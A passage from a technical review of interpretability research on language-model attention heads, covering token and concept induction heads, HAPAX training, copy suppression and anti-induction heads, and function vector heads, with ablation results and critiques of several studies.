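Some heads in Llama-2-7b don't fit into either set. Head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the last tokens of words, including the "ane" of "windowpane". Head 13.23 ranks among the concept heads but has a next-token matching score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues write that such heads may just copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept.

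The one-mechanism view predicts a head of this kind. Its keys could support both kinds of copying if the state at "window" records that "the" came before the token and the state at "ane" records that "the" came before the word. The head would then match on "the" and copy the token or word it found. This is a guess, and a head can divide its attention between two positions without being equally good at both kinds of copying.

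Single-token words are a useful control because the next token is also the word's last token. The two sets of heads should therefore attend to the same position and differ only in what they copy from it. Feucht and colleagues repeated some of the ablations in Llama-2-7b with word length held fixed, using 256 prompts per task. Removing the concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones, but translation still suffered more than verbatim copying did. They suggest that token heads can help with meaning when a word is a single token.

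The gap that remains under the control suggests that the two sets of heads copy different information even from the same position. But the gap is smaller than it was without the control, so part of the original separation probably came from where the heads attend.

The other models depart from the clean pattern in different ways:

| Model | Training tokens | Departure from a clean split |
|---|---|---|
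| Llama-3-8b | over 15 trillion | Changing words to capitals seems to use both sets of heads |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Removing concept heads also harms nonsense copying |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Removing token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms |

Pythia-6.9b shows only half of the double dissociation. Removing its concept heads hurts tasks that depend on meaning far more than surface tasks, but removing its token heads hurts both. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in Pythia because it was trained on much less text than the other models.

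That explanation has two weaknesses. First, Pythia could still copy English words fairly well without its token heads, which is odd if the ablation had damaged both routes, although two weakened routes might be enough for such an easy task. Second, the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the top heads in the two rankings overlap more in OLMo-2-7b than in the Llama models, even though OLMo-2-7b trained on twice as much text as Llama-2-7b.

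Across the four models, a range from token copying to concept copying fits the heads better than two wholly separate sets. Most of the important heads in the Llama models seem to do mainly one kind of copying, while OLMo and Pythia have more that do both.

### Whether concept heads start as token heads

Feucht and colleagues followed individual heads through training in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, using public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The published curves cover only the top four heads of each kind in each model, so they don't show how often this happens.

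A shared origin is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Training might reuse a head that already finds the right part of the text and change what it copies. Other researchers have reported induction heads that turn into function vector heads. It's also possible that models learn token copying early, so many heads do some of it before they develop another function. To find out whether concept heads need to copy tokens first, researchers have to change the training, because observing ordinary training can't show this.

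### Training with less reward for token copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, which first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised, describes such an experiment. The training method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error at every token. HAPAX ignores the error at any token that one-token induction could have predicted, which means any position $j$ in the set

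$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

The training loss leaves out positions where a token and the one before it have already appeared together. If "w ax wing" appears twice, the second "w" still counts toward the loss as long as the token before it differs from the one before the first "w", but the second "ax" and the second "wing" don't. The model still reads the left-out tokens as context.

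The researchers trained one model normally and another with HAPAX. Each had a billion parameters and processed 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX ignored 31.7%. They then tested both models on repeated sequences of 25 random tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's.

Learning from fewer tokens didn't cause the drop. Another model, trained with the same number of positions ignored at random, copied random tokens with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The gap was wider then than at the end of training, so the HAPAX model seems to have learned some token copying later, even without a direct reward for it.

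HAPAX also reduced the number of heads with high prefix-matching scores. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. Among the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, six in the HAPAX model and two in the ordinary model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

Some prefix matching may remain because models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling words. Copying the output of a layer with such a head into an untrained model raised the highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122. So a later head can begin to match prefixes weakly before training teaches it to copy.

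To see what the HAPAX model could still do, the researchers gave both models 34 "abstractive" tasks, which ask for an answer that the model has to produce rather than pick out of the prompt. Each prompt had five worked examples. These are some of the results:

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
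| Country to capital city | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present tense to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Translation into English from eight languages | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentiment of a passage | 64.6% | 17.4% |

The HAPAX model did much worse on sentiment, a task with few possible labels, where a model can often succeed by copying a label from the examples. When no example had the right label, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 2.7% and the HAPAX model's rose to 36.8%. Copying a label always gives the wrong answer in this version of the test, so the average in the second row measures the tendency to copy as well as the ability to do the tasks, and it overstates the advantage of HAPAX.

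Translation, synonyms and antonyms are the tasks most relevant to concept heads. Both models did poorly on them, with less than 3% accuracy on synonyms and antonyms, so the small differences there mean little. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters provides better evidence. The HAPAX model translated 13.3% of words correctly, and the ordinary one 9.6%.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignores near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It reduced random-token copying by 89%, and the average over the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, but translation accuracy rose to 7.9%. So in the smaller models, translation improved as token copying got worse. This suggests that translation isn't built on token copying, although the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind.

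The researchers also scored every head for concept copying with Feucht and colleagues' test. Ranked from highest to lowest, the scores looked much the same with and without HAPAX. However, for these tasks, they report ablating only function vector heads and previous-token heads, so the results don't show whether the HAPAX model uses its concept heads to translate.

Concept heads may survive partly because HAPAX still rewards some repetition. Suppose a text mentions "the cardinals" and later "some cardinals". "Card" hasn't followed "some" before, so HAPAX rewards the model for predicting it. A token induction head can't help with that prediction, but a head that carries the meaning of the earlier word can. The concept copying scores held up even though training didn't directly reward predicting the second "inals", which is the token they measure.

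These results make it unlikely that strong token copying has to develop before concept copying. Both models began to solve the abstractive tasks at about the same point in training, but only the ordinary model had gone through a sudden growth of induction heads. The HAPAX model retained some token copying, so the experiment can't show that concept heads would form without any. It also doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are, because if copying varies along a range, removing the reward for one end could leave the other intact.

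### Later tests with pronouns and names

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (June 2026) looks for a token route as well as the concept heads described earlier. A typical prompt introduces a technician as "he" and a customer as "she", then asks for the technician's pronoun. The researchers propose that a concept route retrieves the technician and the pronoun together, while a token route repeats the most recent pronoun.

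For each route, they ranked heads by activation patching on 50 prompts, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero on 50 others. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 to 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 to 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 to 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 to 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 to 0.08 |
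| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 to 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 to 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 to 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 to 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 to 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 to 0.90 |

For concept copying, removing the same number of random heads never lowered accuracy by more than 0.07. The researchers conclude that many more heads take part in token copying than in concept copying. They also conclude that the two kinds of copying compete, because removing token heads made Llama and Qwen more accurate.

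The results for the token route are hard to trust. The paper gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as +0.40 and −0.36, which don't match the accuracies printed beside them. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 72 random heads lowered accuracy by 0.22, more than half the effect of removing the selected heads. The ranking of heads is also puzzling. In the example prompt from which the researchers copy activations, "he" is the most recent pronoun, but the score favours heads that make "she" more likely, so a head that repeated the most recent pronoun would score badly.

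The researchers report the effect of each set of heads only on its own prompts, so this wouldn't be a double dissociation even without these problems. Repeating the most recent pronoun also isn't token induction, because it doesn't require finding an earlier occurrence of the current token.

The same study tests separation better by using directions in the residual stream instead of heads. The researchers trained a method to find directions that carry a particular kind of information, then swapped those directions between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the most recent pronoun gave the predicted answer 99% of the time on prompts designed to isolate recency, and at most 12% of the time on the others. The directions for stereotypes, such as "he" for a technician, gave it 14% of the time on the recency prompts and 70% on the others.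 This is a double dissociation, but the separation was less clean in the other five models. The result supports separate token and concept routes only if recency and stereotypes use those routes.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to the original contrast by comparing repeating a name exactly with identifying the person in other words. He, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B-Base 100 names in five kinds of prompt. One prompt states that Orwell is a friend and then asks for the friend's name.

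They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but not the final position, where the model answers. They did this by setting the relevant attention weights to zero after softmax, so no other weight changed at that step. Almost half the time, the model identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". These errors resemble the paraphrases Llama-2-7b produced without its token heads, but here the researchers removed no heads.

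He and colleagues conclude that copying exact tokens and retrieving the concept of a person require different computations, but they show only half of the dissociation needed to establish this. They don't report an intervention that leaves exact copying intact while the model loses track of who the person is, so exact copying may just be easier to disrupt. They also count "J. R. R. Tolkien" as an inexact copy of "Tolkien", although the model reproduced the original name and its only error was adding the initials.

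In two of the five kinds of prompt, the model often gave an entirely wrong answer. For example, it answered "Mouse" when asked which item in a list containing "mouse" and "Nobel" was a person's name. The final position attended much less to the name in these prompts. When the researchers restored that attention, almost all the answers identified the right person again, exactly or inexactly. The surrounding words therefore help direct the model's attention to the name. The model almost always failed when the final position could attend to these words but not to the name, so they usually don't store the name themselves.

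He and colleagues also tested which layers do this copying, by letting the final position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the model's 36 layers. Windows in the first half never worked, and two groups of layers in the second half did most of the copying. But they counted exact and inexact answers together, so we can't tell from this test whether the two depend on different layers. This matters because the top concept heads in Feucht and colleagues' models tend to be in earlier layers than many of the token heads.

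Neither of these studies repeats Feucht and colleagues' original experiment, which used only models released by the end of 2024. The pronoun study included a larger model but used its own head rankings, and He and colleagues didn't rank heads. Repeating the experiment in Qwen3-8B-Base would test the split in a newer model and connect it with the results on names. If exact copying of a name depends on token heads, removing them should also make the model answer "George" when the prompt says "Orwell".

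## Is anti-induction the same mechanism with the sign reversed?

Token heads and concept heads copy different things, but both make what they copy more likely. An anti-induction head makes the token it attends to less likely. When a text contains "w ax wing" and later another "w", the head attends to "ax", as an induction head would, but lowers the probability that "ax" comes next. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few such heads in 2022 but did not explain them.

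The simplest explanation is that anti-induction heads are induction heads with a negative output. Changing the sign of the output matrix $W_O$ leaves the QK circuit unchanged and turns every direct increase in a logit into a decrease. Alternatively, the heads may match on something else and only look like induction heads when the text repeats exactly. Both explanations predict the same scores on repeated random tokens but different behavior on ordinary text.

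### Copy suppression

Most of the evidence comes from one head in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 (often written L10H7). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what it does on ordinary web text. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
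3. It lowers the logit of "love", which helps the correct word, "war", to win.

Without the head, GPT-2 small completes the phrase with a second "love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the paper.

An induction head with a reversed output couldn't do this. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, and "and" hasn't occurred before. Head 10.7 looks for an earlier occurrence of the predicted token. If $x_t$ is the current token and $\hat{x}_t$ is the token that earlier layers predict will come next, the two kinds of head attend to position $j$ under different conditions:

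$$\text{induction: } x_{j-1} = x_t \qquad\qquad \text{copy suppression: } x_j = \hat{x}_t$$

On a repeated sequence, both conditions pick out the same position. At the second "w", an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and raises its logit, so the residual stream at "w" contains a prediction of "ax". A copy suppression head in a later layer uses that prediction as its query, attends to the same earlier "ax", and lowers the logit of "ax". The copy suppression head therefore gets a high prefix-matching score and a negative copying score without comparing "w" with anything. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) suspected for this reason, in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, that anti-induction was a case of copy suppression.

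Other situations would separate the two explanations:

| Text so far | What earlier layers predict | Induction head with reversed output | Copy suppression head |
|---|---|---|---|
| w ax wing … w | ax | lowers "ax" | lowers "ax" |
| w ax wing … w | something else | lowers "ax" | leaves "ax" alone |
| All's fair in love and | love | finds no match | lowers "love" |

The circuits also use earlier heads differently. In the original induction circuit, an earlier head supplies information for the keys, whereas in copy suppression, earlier heads supply information for the query. A copy suppression head therefore has to come after the heads that copy. Head 10.7, for example, is in the second-to-last of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

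### What the weights show

McDougall and colleagues tested both halves of this account on the weights of head 10.7. Let $u_T$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token $T$, and let $m_S$ be the vector for token $S$ after the model's first MLP. Leaving out normalisation, the head's weights determine two numbers for every pair of tokens:

$$\text{match}(T,S) = (W_Q u_T)^\top (W_K m_S), \qquad \text{effect}(T,S) = u_T^\top W_O W_V\, m_S$$

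The first measures how strongly a prediction of $T$ draws attention to $S$, and the second measures how much attending to $S$ changes the logit of $T$.

For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a predicted token matched itself better than any other token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head could simply have been matching identical tokens. To check, the researchers used $m_T$ as the query, as if $T$ were the current token rather than a prediction, and the match was much weaker.

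For 84.70% of the vocabulary, an attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On real text, the figure was 78% when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention. Many of the exceptions were words such as "of" and "the", whose appearance in a text gives little reason to expect them again soon.

So the output of head 10.7 fits the reversed-sign explanation, but the way it matches tokens does not. The suppression is also slightly inexact. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", it can lower "prison" most. In 42% of the pairs of positions studied, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a related form. Related forms were those that differed in capitals, spacing, plurals or word endings, so this is much closer to copying with spelling variants than to copying a concept.

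### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, compared with averaging out the head's whole direct effect:

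$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{whole head averaged out}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1% of it, and restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%.

The last figure overstates how well the match is understood. The test keeps the head's real attention weights except those on weakly predicted tokens, so it doesn't show why the head attends where it does. When the researchers recalculated the attention from the predicted token alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments that included counting related words. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% when the researchers restricted only the heads' attention or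 only their output.

Something besides the predicted token therefore contributes to the query. The researchers don't know what it is, but it comes from the same heads that write the prediction, at least in the sentences about names described below. This is still consistent with the head responding to copying by earlier layers, though perhaps not only through the predicted token.

### The link with anti-induction

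In the earlier example "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a few heads copy "Mary" into the prediction, and head 10.7 then lowers its score, although "Mary" is correct. A reversed induction head should instead lower the score of "the", because the last token, "to", appeared earlier and "the" followed it.

McDougall and colleagues compared how strongly heads in several models suppress the correct name in this task with how strongly they show anti-induction on repeated random tokens. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive, and head 10.7 ranked first on both in GPT-2 small. The same heads seem to suppress copying in two tasks that have little else in common, which is good evidence for a general mechanism.

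However, looking only at heads with two positive scores excludes any head that shows anti-induction but raises the correct name, and such heads would be evidence for a second mechanism. The correlation therefore suggests that copy suppression explains many anti-induction heads, but not necessarily all of them.

Removing the heads that copy "Mary" made head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer suppress the name less, which partly compensated for the loss. This supports the idea that the suppressing heads respond to a prediction. The same experiment on random tokens would test the second row of the table. If an anti-induction head stopped attending to "ax" once the ordinary induction heads were removed, copy suppression would explain its behaviour. If it kept attending to it, a reversed output would be the better explanation.

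### Whether the heads suppress only false statements

Head 10.7 can make a correct answer less likely, but other researchers had suggested that heads like it specifically oppose falsehoods. Ortu and colleagues had used prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeat the start of the sentence. Strengthening certain heads made models more likely to give the true answer. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated this work and asked whether the heads suppress falsehoods or any copied answer.

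In GPT-2, two heads, including 10.7, attend to the false answer stated in the prompt. Multiplying this attention by ten raised the number of prompts for which the model gave the fact from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When random heads in the same layers were strengthened by similar amounts, the model mostly still repeated the falsehood.

They then replaced each falsehood with the truth. A head that suppresses only falsehoods should now barely reduce the share of correct answers, but GPT-2's share fell below 70% at the same setting. Pythia-6.9B's also fell below 70%, and its wrong answers were usually "the" or "also". These heads therefore seem to suppress copied answers whether or not those answers are true.

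Other results suggest that better recall of facts explains little of GPT-2's improvement. Some prompts contained the correct answer in the name of their subject, so the model could copy it. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the correct answer in 71% of those prompts and in only 23% of the rest.

Campregher and colleagues describe the heads as having an anti-induction effect, but their experiment can't distinguish a reversed induction head from copy suppression. Because the second sentence repeats the first, the word before the answer is the same in both, and the model also predicts the answer. Either kind of head would therefore suppress the answer.

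In Pythia-6.9B, they also found heads whose effect depended on the kind of answer. Heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the false answer for some categories and the true one for others, so their average effects were close to zero. This could happen if an OV circuit copies some kinds of information and reverses others, in which case the head as a whole wouldn't have a single sign. But they measured the difference between two logits, so a head could also favour the true answer by raising its logit without lowering that of the false one.

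### Copying comes first in training

A head that suppresses predictions copied by other heads should have little use until those heads exist. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that the copying heads formed first in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

The test compared the logits of the two names in the sentences about Mary and John. For a period early in training, all three models gave the higher logit to "John", the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model was correct only 32% of the time at step 2,000, although its general predictions were still improving. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other training runs of a model this size.

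Two interventions showed that copying contributed to the errors. In the first, Dahiya and Blondin took a set of heads chosen on separate prompts and replaced their outputs at the last token with averages from prompts without a repeated name. This moved the preference towards "Mary" in all three models. In the second, they replaced only the information these heads read at the first "John" with information from a prompt that had the other name there. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, so they were copying the name they read.

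The researchers also identified the head that contributed most to the correct preference at the end of training and traced it back. In the smallest model, this was head 8.9:

| Stage of training | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| When accuracy was lowest | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

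If this head had started as a copying head and later changed sign, it should at some point have attended to "John" and raised its logit. But when copying was already harmful, the head had almost no effect on either name. This counts against a simple change of sign during training, though a brief change between measured checkpoints remains possible.

Finally, putting only the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the early model raised the average difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" from −0.753 to +0.849. Across the three models, this closed 35% to 68% of the gap between early and final performance. The early model therefore already supplied much of the information that the mature head needed, even though its own version of the head made little use of it.

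That information might be the prediction of "John", as copy suppression requires, or a signal that "John" has appeared twice, and these experiments don't distinguish the two. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why copying comes first, since the training data could produce the same order. Their finding fits one of the explanations McDougall and colleagues considered for why suppression develops, that earlier heads learn to copy too readily and later ones correct them.

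### A head that reverses the match

A head's match can also be reversed. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to whatever doesn't belong to a set. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attends to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Choosing a city at random would give 20%.

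The explanation is in the QK circuit, which turns a positive similarity between a country and its own cities into a negative one. Luger and colleagues calculated a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, subtracted each group's average, and measured cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the residual stream, before the head applied its query and key weights, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17. After the head applied them, a country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities.

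The near-zero figure for other cities suggests that the head avoids a country's own cities rather than searching for foreign ones, and that the foreign city gets more attention because it is left over. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression, but the head suppresses attention rather than a token's probability, and they don't show that it lowers any logits.

The sign of the match and the sign of the output also need separate descriptions. An induction head with a reversed output attends to "ax" and makes it less likely. With a reversed match, it would attend little to "ax" and spread its attention over the rest of the text.

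On ordinary text, the head is harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, it mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27. This fits the same rule, but many of the head's other examples don't, and the researchers say they understand the head only partly.

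### Not copying without suppressing

A model can also avoid a repeat because its induction heads don't attend to the earlier word. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studies sentences in which repeating a word is sometimes natural. Suppose Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. Someone can then say she will go to France or Spain or Germany or France, although the second "France" is logically redundant.

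People supplied the repeated word 72% of the time after a context of this kind, but only 28% of the time after a plain list of the countries that named one of them twice. The larger language models tested mostly showed the same contrast.

To explain it, Boguraev and colleagues examined nine of the induction heads that matter most for copying in Llama-2-7b. At the end of "Germany or", these heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the first kind of context, but not in the control. They describe the model as suppressing its copying mechanism in the control. But if the heads just don't attend to "France", no component has to lower its logit.

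Plain token matching may explain much of this result. The first context contains "Germany or France", so an induction head at a later "Germany or" has an exact match. The control sentence doesn't contain the word "or". The heads were also much less active when the first context had "France or Germany" instead, as you would expect if they match the preceding tokens.

A separate experiment found that the model's states for the two mentions of "France" carry different information about their contexts, so the heads could use more than the tokens themselves, but the attention measurements don't show that they do. The researchers didn't ablate the heads in this experiment either, so another head might still lower "France" in the control.

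Ablation can distinguish the two ways of avoiding a repeat. Removing a head that suppresses a word should make the word more likely, while removing a head that ignores it should make little difference. Comparing the head's output between two prompts is less conclusive, as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) illustrates. The study examined heads in Gemma 3 12B that help the model move away from its original answer when a question contains a negation, and replaced their outputs with those from the same question without the negation.

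For head 31.13, restoring only what it had read from the answer tokens raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129 nats, making the answer about 14% more likely. The negation had therefore made this part of the head's output less favourable to the original answer. The head might have been suppressing the answer, or only copying it less strongly. Restoring the output removes any suppression and brings back any copying, so this comparison alone can't distinguish the two.

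### Where the sign may really be reversed

The best candidates for induction heads with a reversed output are in the model trained with HAPAX. Several of its prefix-matching heads reduce the likelihood of the token that an induction head would copy. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the HAPAX paper, compares these heads to anti-induction heads.

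HAPAX directly encourages a model to develop such heads. Training excludes repeated pairs of tokens from the loss, so wherever a prediction counts, every token that previously followed the current one is wrong. A head that finds those tokens and lowers their probability therefore always helps, even if no other head predicts them. The HAPAX model also became worse at repeating passages from Wikipedia as training went on, as expected if it was learning to avoid repetition.

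These heads could still be doing copy suppression, because the HAPAX model kept some ability to copy random tokens. Şahin and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages, which shows how the heads affect the prediction but not what their queries contain. The test proposed for anti-induction heads in general would also work here. It would involve removing the few heads that still copy and checking whether the suspected anti-induction heads keep attending to the same positions.

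A reversed sign describes part of several heads well, but researchers haven't yet shown that it describes a whole anti-induction head. Head 10.7 reverses the output of a copying head and matches on the model's prediction. The same-set head reverses a match, and its output is unknown. Calling either one an induction head with the sign changed would leave out the circuit that makes it different.

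## Is passing on a task a form of induction?

Suppose a prompt lists "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early: late", then ends with "big:". The answer, "small", isn't in the prompt, so no head can copy it. Some heads still attend from the last colon to the earlier answers, as an induction head would, and their output at that colon leads the model to give an opposite. These heads pass on the task that the examples demonstrate, not a token or the meaning of a word.

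Researchers disagree about whether passing on a task is induction. Some treat it as a separate mechanism, while others describe heads that pass on a task, or a relation between two words, as "symbolic" or "semantic" induction heads. Token and concept heads lead a model to repeat a token or a meaning, respectively. If passing on a task also counts as induction, a single account of induction must explain how a head can use earlier text to produce a word whose meaning appears nowhere in that text.

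### What a function vector does

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that could restore a task to a prompt that no longer demonstrated it:

1. They gave a model many prompts with worked examples of one task, such as antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
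3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Averaging the rise over prompts and tasks gives a head's function vector score. Let $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ be the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tasks, $\tilde P_t$ the shuffled prompts for task $t$, and $y_p$ the right answer to prompt $p$. Then

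$$\text{FV}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{p \in \tilde P_t}\Big[P\big(y_p \mid p,\ a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y_p \mid p\big)\Big]$$

The heads with the highest scores are the function vector heads. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 20 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7b. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task, $v_t = \sum_h \bar a_h^{\,t}$.

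To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | With the vector | Shuffled examples | With the vector |
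|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a given word usually means, it produced the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

The vector seems to do more than raise the logits of likely answers. That may be part of its effect for capital cities, where its top tokens include Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, but for antonyms the top tokens are words such as "lesser", "wrong" and "negate", which suggest reversal in general. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens as the originals. With these, accuracy without examples fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities, and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms.

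The original vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers, so later layers seem to do the task. This explains how one vector can produce opposites, even though no fixed offset leads from every word to its opposite. The vector triggers a later computation that turns "big" into "small".

The vector describes a task partly because of how it is computed. Averaging a head's output over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one word, even if the head normally passes on the word too. The experiments therefore show that these heads carry the task, but not whether they also carry anything else.

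In GPT-J, the top heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. This resembles prefix matching but is hard to interpret, because if every answer follows a colon, a token induction head at the last colon will also attend to the earlier answers. Repeated random text is a better test, and on it only some of the top heads attend like induction heads.

### Which heads few-shot tasks depend on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama-2-7b. They ranked the heads in each model by prefix matching on random tokens and by function vector score, then took the top 2% of each ranking. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

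These percentages depend on very few heads. The top 2% is one head in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest, where an overlap of 5% is one head. The two sets are mostly different heads, but their rankings are related. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and the induction heads ranked about as high on function vector score. A typical function vector head therefore does much more prefix matching than an average head.

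This complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry tasks. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version of each ablation. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. To remove heads, they replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with averages. They then tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

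In the first version, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function vector heads. In the second version, for models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

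The results differed for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement with earlier work.

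That measure can hide some of what function vector heads do, because a head that lowers both losses equally doesn't change the difference between them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) found a pattern close to this in an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. With 9% of the heads removed, the harm from losing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens. The harm from losing induction heads kept growing along the text but stayed smaller, even for late tokens.

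### Models that rely more on induction heads

Kapl and colleagues were mainly interested in two other ways to build a deep model. A grown model starts with four layers, and training periodically duplicates a block of layers from the middle until there are 36. A looped model has fewer layers but runs some of them more than once. Their looped model runs a block of eight layers twice, with ten layers before it and ten after. Both models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens as the ordinary one.

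The grown and looped models both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. When the researchers removed a large share of the induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, these two models lost more few-shot performance. The removal also shrank the drop in loss along a text more in these models. For late tokens, induction heads eventually mattered more than function vector heads in both.

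Duplication probably explains part of this in the grown model. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four layers, both of which were already matching prefixes before the first duplication. Function vector heads appeared later, so they went through fewer rounds of duplication.

The balance between the two kinds of head therefore depends on how researchers build the model. But the main result of the 2025 study held up. In all three models, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

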